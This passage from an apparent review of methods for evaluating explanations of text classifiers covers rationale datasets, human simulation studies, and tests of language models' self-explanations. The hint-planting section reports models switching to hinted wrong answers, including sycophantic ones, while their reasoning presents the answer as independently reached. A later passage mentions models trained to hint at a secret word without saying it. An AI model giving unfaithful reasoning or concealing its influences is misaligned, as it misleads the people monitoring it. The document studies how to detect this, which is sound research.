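IoU-F1 and AUPRC rank the first two classifiers in opposite orders. The one trained on any annotator's marks scores more than three times as high as the other on IoU-F1, but less than a third as high on AUPRC. Across about ten classifiers, the correlation between the two measures was 0.01. The measures differ partly because IoU-F1 uses a fixed set of marked words, while AUPRC uses the full ranking and accounts for how many annotators marked each word. As with measures of faithfulness, evaluators should choose one before they see the results.

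A classifier whose attention training used randomly sampled tokens had the best IoU-F1. Its lead over the majority version is small, and each result comes from a single training run, so random tokens probably aren't better. But if they do about as well as human marks, IoU-F1 doesn't measure how closely a classifier follows human reasons.

Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate 40 explanations and found little agreement among them. On one post that expressed hostility indirectly, ratings of plausibility ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. The raters also scored faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against.

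### Marked words for moral labels

Most collections with human rationales concern sentiment, facts or hate speech. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) covers moral values, with 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Its name refers to the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, but its tweets come from collections of hate speech and offensive language. Annotators gave each moral tweet up to three labels and marked the words supporting each label.

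Only the Portuguese tweets had two annotators. After they discussed and resolved misunderstandings, the annotators' rationales had an average IoU of 0.55 to 0.63, depending on whether the label was their first, second or third choice. The 704 English tweets had one annotator. Without knowing how closely a second person would have agreed, we can't tell whether an explanation's score is high or low.

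The scoring rule affects the results here too. Trager and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to label the tweets and quote the words behind each moral label. With one prompt, its Portuguese rationales had an IoU of 0.099. When they compared each rationale with all the human rationales for the tweet and kept the best match, the same output scored 0.442. This second rule can give a high score to a rationale that quotes the words behind a different label.

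Trager and colleagues also encouraged annotators not to mark the same words for more than one label, which creates a problem for multi-label classifiers. In "Our own senator cheated us", an annotator who marks "cheated" for cheating would tend to mark only "our own" for betrayal. A classifier might rely on "cheated" for both labels, as many readers would, and a faithful explanation of the betrayal label would then score lower for including it. Anyone collecting new rationales for a moral classifier should let annotators reuse words and have at least two people mark every tweet.

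## Testing whether people can use the explanations

An explanation can highlight the same words as a human annotator without helping the reader. A moderator may agree that "cheated" is a good reason for the label "cheating" and still be unable to predict how the classifier will label the next tweet. Researchers test whether an explanation helps by giving people a task that it should make easier. Four designs are common for text classifiers.

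| Design | What participants see | What earns a point | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | New texts, after or alongside explanations of the classifier's labels | Predicting the classifier's label | People who see the same texts without explanations |
| Counterfactual simulation | A text, its label, an explanation and an edited version of the text | Predicting the label of the edited version | People who see everything except the explanation |
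| Choosing between two models | A text and two explanations, one from each model | Picking the model that does better on new texts | People who see random highlights |
| Deciding with the classifier's help | A text, the classifier's label and an explanation | Reaching the correct decision | People who see only the text and label, and people who work alone |

People who see a label and an explanation may do better than unaided people because of the label alone, so the last design needs two comparison groups.

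In a simulation test, the correct answer is the label the classifier predicted, even when that prediction was wrong. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) uses the text's true label instead. Crowd workers saw only a text's most important words and chose a label, and the explanation method got credit if their most common choice matched the true label. This rule penalises faithful explanations of a classifier's mistakes, because those explanations should lead people to the wrong label.

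### Guessing labels from highlighted words

Nguyen used forward simulation to check whether word-removal scores are related to how well people predict a classifier's labels. The texts were film reviews and newsgroup messages about Christianity or atheism. Crowd workers saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed which label a small neural network had given it. Five workers judged each explanation.

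With random highlights, workers guessed 52% of the film review labels correctly. With LIME, they reached 80% using 500 variants per text and 85% using 5,000. They also reached 85% with gradients, and 87% with leave-one-out. The benefit was smaller for the newsgroup messages, where accuracy rose from 62% with random highlights to between 74% and 79% with real ones.

Workers often guessed the label they would have chosen themselves. With ten random highlights, they correctly guessed the network's label for 65% of the positive reviews it had labelled correctly, but for only 36% of those it had labelled negative. Gradient highlights raised these figures to 94% and 73%. The texts that the classifier mislabels are the most informative ones to show people, because their own reading of the text leads them to the wrong guess.

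The correlation between removal scores and the share of workers who guessed right was also higher when the network made mistakes. For the film reviews, the correlation with AOPC was about 0.15 where the network was right and 0.29 to 0.37 where it was wrong. For newsgroup messages that the network had correctly labelled as one of the two topics, it was −0.16. One email from the atheism group shows how workers can guess wrong despite a good removal score. The network confidently labelled it Christian, and the highlighted words, which included "thanks", "question" and "seminary", were more common in the Christian group. Removing a few of them changed the label, so the explanation was probably faithful. But most of these words mean nothing in particular to a lay reader, and the workers guessed atheism.

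With only five workers per explanation, chance variation would weaken these correlations. But a fifth of the explanations were random highlights, which do badly on both measures and so strengthen the correlations. In a separate experiment, Nguyen replaced progressively more of the ten highlighted words with random ones, and both removal scores and workers' accuracy fell. Removal scores can evidently detect a badly damaged explanation, but they are less helpful for choosing among good methods. On the newsgroup messages, leave-one-out had the highest AOPC, yet workers did slightly better with gradients.

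### Explanations that give the answer away

These workers saw highlights on the same text whose label they had to guess. A method with access to the label that highlighted "brilliant" in every review labelled positive would do very well on such a test, regardless of what the network had relied on. Success shows that the highlights communicate the label, but it doesn't show that people have learned how the classifier behaves.

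Hase and Bansal designed the experiments in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to prevent explanations from giving away the label. In their forward test, participants studied 16 texts with the classifier's labels and then predicted its labels for new texts. They then studied the same 16 texts with explanations and predicted the labels for the new texts again. They never saw explanations for the new texts. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an explanation for the original text and had to predict the label of an edited version.

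Hase and Bansal also made sure that participants couldn't succeed by classifying the texts themselves. If a classifier is right about 80% of texts, someone who ignores it and labels every text correctly will score 80% as a simulator. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, which reduces that person's score to 50%. A test of a moral classifier also needs balanced labels. Only about 6% of the tweets in the Twitter corpus are labeled "subversion", so a participant who always answers "not subversion" would otherwise look like an excellent simulator.

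The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation:

- **Anchor** gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the label very likely.
- **Decision Boundary** shows a series of edits that would change the label.
- **Prototype** shows a similar training example, and comes from a classifier built to work by such comparisons.
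- **Composite** combines the other four.

On excerpts from film reviews, participants predicted 63% of the labels correctly before they saw explanations. The average change afterwards ranged from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.8, and none of the changes was statistically significant. LIME improved accuracy by 11 points on tabular data about people's incomes. Prototype explanations improved accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, averaged over text and tables. These were the only two significant results among twenty comparisons, and we would expect about one significant result by chance if no explanation had any effect.

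A highlighted word may not help people predict the label of a new text that lacks it. The classifier labelled a review describing "a bittersweet film" positive, and Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, so Anchor's rule no longer applied. Only 7 of 13 participants, across all the methods, predicted that the label would change to negative.

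Everyone saw the examples twice and predicted the same texts twice, so practice could account for some of any improvement. Comparing them with a group that repeated both rounds without explanations would show how much.

A more recent study had better results with text. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), concept-based explanations significantly improved people's predictions of a classifier's labels for beer reviews and news articles. But participants already predicted 81% and 71% of the labels correctly without an explanation, and the researchers chose these two tasks because people found them hardest. Explanations would have even less room to help on easier texts.

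### Letting participants edit the text

People may understand part of what a classifier does without being able to predict its labels. Someone who knows that "senator" pushes a tweet towards "cheating" still has to weigh it against every other word to predict the label. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore asked participants to edit text to change the classifier's label, as well as to predict it.

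The classifiers in the study sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, against almost 90% for the classifiers, so participants could not rely on their own answers to predict a classifier's label. For each training review, they guessed the classifier's label, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing what it said about the stay. They saw the new score after each edit. After every two training reviews, they did the same with a test review that had no highlights. Each of the 173 participants worked through 20 training and 10 test reviews, with about 25 participants per explanation type.

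The table shows the results for BERT. The last two rows use a "student", a simple linear model that the researchers trained to imitate BERT's labels. One group saw highlights based on the student's word weights. Another also saw lists of the 20 words that the student associated most strongly with each label.

| Explanation during training | BERT's labels guessed correctly | Fall in BERT's confidence, test reviews | Labels changed, test reviews |
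|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Student's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| Student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, but the word lists more than doubled their success at editing. LIME and Integrated Gradients did not clearly help once the highlights were removed. The word lists give the general pattern directly, whereas local explanations show what mattered in one review at a time, so participants would have had to work out the pattern from 20 of them.

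Editing also provides some evidence about the classifier. If BERT's confidence falls when people edit a text by following a word list, the words on the list probably affect BERT, even though they came from a different model. The other tests with people don't check this.

The same experiment gives a less certain result for a logistic regression, whose weights describe exactly how it works. Participants who had seen the weights lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points on test reviews, compared with 5.9 points for those who had not. Arora and colleagues describe the difference as significant, but their 95% interval for it runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, which includes zero. The weights also did not clearly help participants predict the model's labels.

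### Nine methods on three tasks

An explanation that helps with one task may be useless for another. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested this in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* by comparing nine explanation methods on three tasks. They used Amazon reviews labeled positive or negative, and abstracts of articles in computer science, mathematics or physics. On each dataset they trained a convolutional network, which detects informative phrases of two to four words. The macro F1 scores were 0.90 for the reviews and 0.94 for the abstracts.

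They also trained a deliberately poor version of each network. The review version was trained for one pass through the data instead of eight, and scored 0.81. The abstract version was trained on only one narrow topic per field, such as quantum physics for physics, and scored 0.85.

1. **Choosing the better model.** Participants saw a text that both networks had given the same label, with the top three words or phrases behind each network's decision. They picked the more reasonable network.
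2. **Guessing the label.** Participants saw only the top three words or phrases from a text that the good network had labelled with over 90% confidence. They guessed what kind of text it was, and the explanation scored well if they chose the network's label.
3. **Resolving an uncertain case.** The good network's confidence was below 70%. Participants saw its label, its probabilities, and the top three pieces of evidence for and against the label, but not the text. They guessed the true label.

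A right answer scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer scored −1 or −0.5. In the first two tasks, participants could also state no preference, which scored 0. Someone who is always confident therefore has to be right 85% of the time, not 70%, to average 0.70.

Each task used 100 texts per dataset, and the network (or both networks, in the first task) had mislabelled half of them. For the reviews, 367 crowd workers answered the questions, and each question received three answers. For the abstracts, 121 graduates and postgraduate students answered them, and each question received one answer.

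The methods included two random baselines, LIME, and word and phrase versions of LRP and DeepLIFT. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni added two of their own. One, Grad-CAM-Text, uses gradients to find the phrases the network's filters responded to. The other trains decision trees to imitate the network's final layers.

| Method | Better model, reviews | Better model, abstracts | Guess label, reviews | Guess label, abstracts | Uncertain case, reviews | Uncertain case, abstracts |
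|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
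| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

Participants were mostly unable to pick the better model. On the reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights, and the three workers who answered each question hardly agreed. On the abstracts, the phrase versions of LRP and DeepLIFT helped somewhat when both networks were right (scoring 0.24 and 0.22), but not when both were wrong. Participants also tended to prefer whichever network had more highlighted text and to penalise phrases that ran across the end of a sentence, although neither has much to do with which network is better.

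LIME was clearly the best method for helping people guess the network's label. It did almost as well on the network's mistakes as on its correct labels, so its words conveyed what the network had decided even when the network was wrong. LRP and DeepLIFT found convincing words mainly for correct labels. Phrases worked better than single words for both methods, probably because they carry some context. But this task has the leak described earlier, so LIME's score is weak evidence that people understood the network, and even weaker evidence that the words were faithful.

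For the uncertain reviews, participants mostly followed the network. LIME scored 0.50 when the network was right and −0.45 when it was wrong, and random words scored almost the same, at 0.53 and −0.43. The explanations seem to have added little to the label and probabilities shown beside them. A group that saw only the label and probabilities would have shown whether this was so.

LRP phrases did best on the uncertain abstracts, partly by accident. In one case the network classified a computer science abstract as physics, and LRP highlighted "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. The participant recognised the phrase as computer science and confidently gave the right answer. LIME is better at finding evidence for each class, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suspect that this left people undecided, so a method that justifies labels well can evidently still be poor at helping people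 correct them.

### Helping people decide

In practice, a moderator would see the text as well as the explanation, and could often decide without the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much an explanation could add to what people already know, using data from two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts. The explanations contained useful information that people lacked, and all three kinds reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged the sentiment of reviews, and most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people could tell from reading the reviews themselves. Researchers could have used this analysis to predict, before running the sentiment experiment, that explanations wouldn't help.

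People can also change their answers without improving them. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), crowd workers classified political news articles, first alone and then with an AI's explanation. The format of the explanation substantially affected how often they switched answers and how confident they were. Their political leaning and education did not predict their first answers. An evaluator should count switches from wrong to right separately from switches from right to wrong, because a persuasive explanation can produce both.

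### Satisfaction and usefulness

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than measuring whether it did, but the two methods can give opposite results. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, had 42 people label film reviews as positive or negative, with and without explanations. They compared LIME and Anchors with two simple models that approximate the classifier as a whole, a logistic regression and a decision tree. They measured usefulness by how much an explanation shortened people's response times.

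Anchors ranked as the most useful, but people gave it 2.62 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 3.04 for the logistic regression. Of the 39 who chose the explanation they trusted most, 27 picked the logistic regression and only one picked Anchors. Some said they made their choice because the words related to films or sounded like a review, which is a judgement about plausibility.

The contrast is striking, but time saved is a questionable measure of usefulness. A hint can save time because people accept it without reading the review, and Cesarini and colleagues don't report whether the faster answers were correct. Participants labelled the reviews themselves rather than predicting the classifier's output, so the experiment can't show whether they understood the classifier. The satisfaction ratings and the choice of a trusted explanation each came from a single review per participant.

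Hase and Bansal tested the link between ratings and understanding more directly. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind a label, then predicted the label of the edited text. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A small positive relationship is possible, but this result is too weak a basis for choosing a method.

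Trust is no better a substitute. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a machine's predictions even when the words were random. Perceptions are still worth studying for their own sake. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) examines whether people see a text classifier differently after correcting its labels or its highlighted words. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a questionnaire on how predictable users find a system. An evaluator could combine the questionnaire with a simulation test to see whether people who feel they can predict the classifier actually can.

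### How many answers a study needs

Suppose people predict 60% of a classifier's labels correctly without explanations, and an evaluator wants to detect a rise to 70%. A common standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of answers needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353

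The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets is the sum of the variances of a single answer in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a small improvement takes many answers. A rise from 60% to 65% would need about 1,470 answers per group.

The calculation assumes independent answers, but answers from the same person are correlated because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, the evaluator has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 670 answers from 67 people instead of 353 answers from 36. Answers about the same text are also correlated, which is a reason to use many texts.

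By this standard, several of the studies above are small. Hase and Bansal collected between 181 and 320 answers per method on text, from only a handful of people each. For LIME on film reviews, they estimated a rise of 1 point with a margin of error of almost 10 points, so LIME may have helped a good deal or done harm. Arora and colleagues had about 750 guesses per group, and their interval for LIME's effect on people's guesses runs from −5.5 to +5.4 points, which is much better evidence against a large benefit. Small studies remain common. For example, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which uses counterfactual simulation to test language models' explanations of their own answers, had 28 student volunteers.

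### Language models as participants

Testing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models instead. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave language models concept-based explanations of text classifiers and had them predict the classifiers' labels. The main experiment used GPT-4o mini, covered 24,560 combinations of settings and cost about $7 in total.

 

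The explanations made no detectable difference when the classifiers' labels kept their real names. GPT-4o mini apparently labelled the texts itself, without using what it had learned about the classifier. When the researchers replaced names such as "Surgeon" with "Class_0", the explanations clearly helped. An evaluator could disguise "cheating" in the same way, though a capable model may infer the disguised label's meaning from the examples. GPT-4o mini and two Gemini models ranked the explanation methods similarly, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof people would do the same.

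Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 language models adapted versions of five studies that had used human participants, and checked whether the models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. A random order of three conditions has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order half the time.

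One of the human studies had a version in which people sorted short biographies by occupation with a classifier's help. The language models did this task so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers, and the researchers left this version out of their main results. For this reason, they advise extra caution with text classification. The problem will probably get worse as models improve and need less help.

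Other researchers ask language models to judge explanations rather than use them. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compares such judges with 38 people, mostly researchers and students. *XAI-Arena* (2026) proposes a framework for the same purpose and notes that a judge's performance depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. Even if a judge matched human ratings perfectly, its ratings would have the same weaknesses as theirs.

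It is also unclear which people a language model stands in for. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria in tests of AI agents, and found the simulated users unreliable. Explaining a text classifier is a different task, but the readers of its explanations vary at least as much. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models alongside user studies, for example to decide which methods are worth testing on people.

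## When the classifier is a large language model

A language model that labels tweets from a prompt can also generate explanations for its labels in plain English, which BERT can't. These self-explanations take almost no extra work to produce and usually sound sensible, but they can be false even when they are convincing.

Several of the earlier tests are impractical for large language models. Recursive ROAR and planted cues both require training, and few researchers can retrain a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Harbison and Goel (2026) point out in *LEX-EC* that researchers also can't access a closed model's weights, gradients or activations, which rules out any method that needs them. That leaves changing the text or the prompt and seeing what happens to the label.

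The prompt is part of the classifier, and it also affects the reasons the model gives. Harbison and Goel had GPT-4o mini read students' forum introductions, judge whether each writer was extraverted, and explain its judgement. They compared two prompts that were identical except that one told the model to prioritise linguistic evidence. With that instruction, the explanations shifted towards language and style, though some still cited topics. Someone who read only the explanations might think the classifier had largely stopped using topics, when it may just have followed an instruction about what to cite.

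Evaluators should therefore use the same prompt and dated model version throughout, and send some tweets twice unchanged. If 5% of the labels differ between identical runs, a test in which 8% change shows very little effect.

### Removing the words the model cites

Suppose a model labels "Our own senator cheated us" as cheating and names "cheated" as the most important word. The evaluator replaces that word with "[REDACTED]" and asks for the label again in a new conversation, so that the first label can't influence the second. The explanation passes if the label changes.

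In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used this check, introduced by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy in 2024, to test two sizes of Tulu-2, a model based on Llama 2, on the sentiment of tweets. When the models had to name exactly one word as their explanation, removing that word changed the label in 12% of cases for the smaller model and 14% for the larger.

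These figures are low, but even a perfect explanation would have scored well below 100%. To build training data, Doi and colleagues removed each word in turn and found the one whose removal lowered the label's probability most. Removing even that word changed the label in only 34% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The words the models named therefore scored between a third and a half of the possible maximum. Without knowing this maximum, readers could not tell whether a low score meant that the explanations were poor or that most tweets contain several words supporting the same label.

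Doi and colleagues then trained the models to name the most influential word. On new tweets, the smaller model's score rose from 12% to 30%, close to the ceiling, and the larger one's rose from 14% to 26%. On news topics, however, the smaller model's score fell from 25% to 20%. The researchers discarded answers that named more than one word, because removing more words makes a label change more likely.

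### Asking for an edit that changes the label

An evaluator can instead ask the model to edit the tweet so that the model's label would change, then submit the edited tweet in a new conversation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models on film reviews and sentence pairs. It also measured the share of edits that fell on words people had marked as evidence for the label. The table shows six of the models.

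| Model | Label changed, film reviews | Label changed, sentence pairs | Edits on marked words, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 22% | 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80% | 65% | 36% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 87% | 44% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% | 29% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 65% | 80% | 33% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94% | 94% | 54% |

Larger models did much better, and the share of labels changed rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. All ten models date from 2024, so current ones may do better still.

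In another version, the model first listed the words behind its label and then changed only those. This usually moved the edits towards the words people had marked. Kalyvas and colleagues also report that it made the explanations less faithful, but their figures are mixed. Compared with the basic prompt, the edits changed the label more often in 11 of 20 settings and less often in nine.

A high score on this test may reflect writing skill rather than self-knowledge. In the example that accompanies the prompts, a model turns a review calling a film dull and predictable into one calling it engaging and enjoyable. Almost any sentiment classifier would change its label, so we learn little about this one from the edit. A useful control is to have a different model write the edits. If those change the label just as often, the classifier's own edits aren't evidence of self-knowledge.

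Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) designed a stricter test in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They turned small tables of data, such as a person's age and education, into sentences and asked seven models whether the person earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations of values, so they could get a model's answer for every one and find the smallest change that would reverse a given answer.

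When asked simply for a change that would reverse the answer, the models succeeded 97% of the time on average, but often changed far more than necessary. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the maximum size and number of rooms and floors in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models succeeded only 36% of the time on the income data, because they changed too little. Unstable answers don't explain the failures, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

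Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, yet their larger models usually succeeded. This is probably because a small edit, such as replacing "dull" with "engaging", can change the meaning a lot, so a model can make it without being able to predict exactly where its own label would change. Replacing "cheated" with "helped" would be just as easy. In a harder test of a moral classifier, the evaluator would give the model a series of verbs, such as "cheated", "misled" and "disappointed", and ask for the mildest one that would still get the label "cheating". The evaluator could then check which label the model gives for each verb.

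### Planting a hint in the prompt

A hint is a cue planted in the prompt. The evaluator asks the model to label a tweet, then asks again with an added remark such as "I think this one is about betrayal". If the label changes from cheating to betrayal, the remark probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention its influence.

Researchers have mostly used hints to study chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Someone then has to judge whether this reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, March 2026) shows how much measured faithfulness depends on that judgment.

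Young used data from a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), in which 12 open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The hints pointed to wrong answers in five ways. Some attributed the answer to an authority such as a professor (sycophancy), some told the model that it had given this answer before (consistency), and others involved the question's metadata, a grader or unethically obtained information. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer. Young had three automatic judges decide whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint:

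- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- The same patterns, with a panel of three language models voting on the cases they missed, found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

The highest and lowest rates were 12.9 points apart on identical text. For individual models, the panel and Claude differed by up to 30.6 points. Qwen3.5-27B ranked as the most faithful of the 12 models according to the panel but seventh according to Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth according to the panel and third according to Claude.

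| Type of hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |

This table omits the pattern list because its published rates by hint type average 82%, not 74%, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. The other two judges' figures are consistent.

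For sycophancy, the panel accepted 883 acknowledgements that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only two that the panel didn't. A typical disputed answer notes that the professor suggested B, works through the problem and says that it also arrives at B. The panel counts this as faithful because it mentions the hint, but Claude doesn't because the text presents B as the result of independent work.

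Young considers both readings defensible. But in these cases the model gave a different answer without the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false. Claude's standard is therefore closer to the usual meaning of faithfulness. Mentioning the hint is still useful to people monitoring the model, because it shows them where to look. No people labelled the cases, so neither judge's labels can serve as a reference answer. Claude could also be too lenient, as when it counted the phrase "expected format" as a reference to the metadata hint.

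### Comparing results across papers

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 94.8% of cases according to the panel and 74.8% according to Claude. An earlier paper by Yanda Chen and others reported 39%, using a different prompt and version of the model. If one paper reports 60% for one model and another paper reports 85% for a different model, the whole difference could come from the judges.

Young recommends publishing the judge's full prompt, using at least two judges and reporting the range. This helps within one paper, but a reader comparing two papers also needs the same judge to assess both sets of answers. That is affordable if the authors publish the answers, since Claude judged all 10,276 cases for $49. Even then, one paper's hints may be easier to acknowledge than the other's.

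A yes-or-no question removes the need for a judge. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used one on moral judgements. A model read a post from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with a user's opinion of the poster. The model gave a verdict, then said whether the verdict would change if the opinion were removed. The researchers could check this answer by removing the opinion and asking for a verdict again.

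Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on examples of how changes to a prompt had affected their behaviour. Both became clearly better at the question about hints, which was not part of that training. But they only matched or approached Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that had read the same conversations. In another experiment, a Llama model learned to predict a Qwen model's behaviour as well as the Qwen model itself did, and vice versa. These results therefore give no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its answers. An evaluator should treat a self-explanation as a prediction and compare it with an outside model's prediction.

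### Features inside the model

With an open-weight model, an evaluator can also look for explanations in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a simple linear classifier can identify moral foundations from the activations in a model's middle layers. Like plots of BERT's vectors, this evidence shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it to choose a label.

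The October 2026 paper *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests this difference. The researchers ran film review sentences through GPT-2 Small and used a sparse autoencoder to express its activations as a combination of 32,768 features. They trained a small classifier to predict sentiment from the features and used SHAP to score each feature's influence on the classifier. They then increased the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

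The table shows rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects for 116 features. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Linear probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |

SHAP weakly indicated which features mattered, but did not indicate whether they made GPT-2 more positive or more negative. For the neural network probe, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. This supports the earlier caution about treating agreement between methods as evidence of faithfulness.

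The researchers used SHAP to explain the probe, and SHAP's calculation is exact for a linear probe. The interventions tested GPT-2, which may use the features differently, so the result doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe. The researchers chose this mismatch because people who explain a probe usually want to learn about the language model.

The lack of correlation with direction also has a simpler cause. The SHAP scores in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, each score is the feature's weight times the difference between its average activation in those sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same dataset, so the true difference should be about zero, and the sign of the score is largely due to chance. Scores for single sentences don't have this problem, and they did somewhat better on direction.

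The researchers also edited sentences to see whether SHAP could pick out the features whose activation changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a clause expressing sentiment, but only 0.52 when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. If the same holds for moral labels, SHAP may help explain why a tweet with "cheated" got its label, but not why the tweet lost the label after the word was deleted.

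### Descriptions of internal states

The English descriptions that led Anthropic researchers to faulty training data came from a natural language autoencoder, a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text".

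Šekrst and Geld objected that training rewards any description from which a second model can rebuild the activation, even a wrong one. Suppose a description reads, "The text accuses a senator of cheating, and the model is choosing a label based on fairness." The second model may be able to rebuild the activation from the first half alone. If so, changing "fairness" to "the senator's party" could leave the reconstruction almost as good, even though the explanation is now quite different.

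In an experiment that fits this argument, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction most on average, but removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated false ones. A false claim can therefore improve the reconstruction if it is close to the truth. The experiment didn't cover claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to check.

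Descriptions can still lead to a test. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, a description indicated that Claude planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's internal state. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. The intervention, rather than the quality of the reconstruction, provides good evidence that the state affected the rhyme.

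Another objection is that a description may just repeat the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some evidence against this. In one experiment, the models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, but the descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text.

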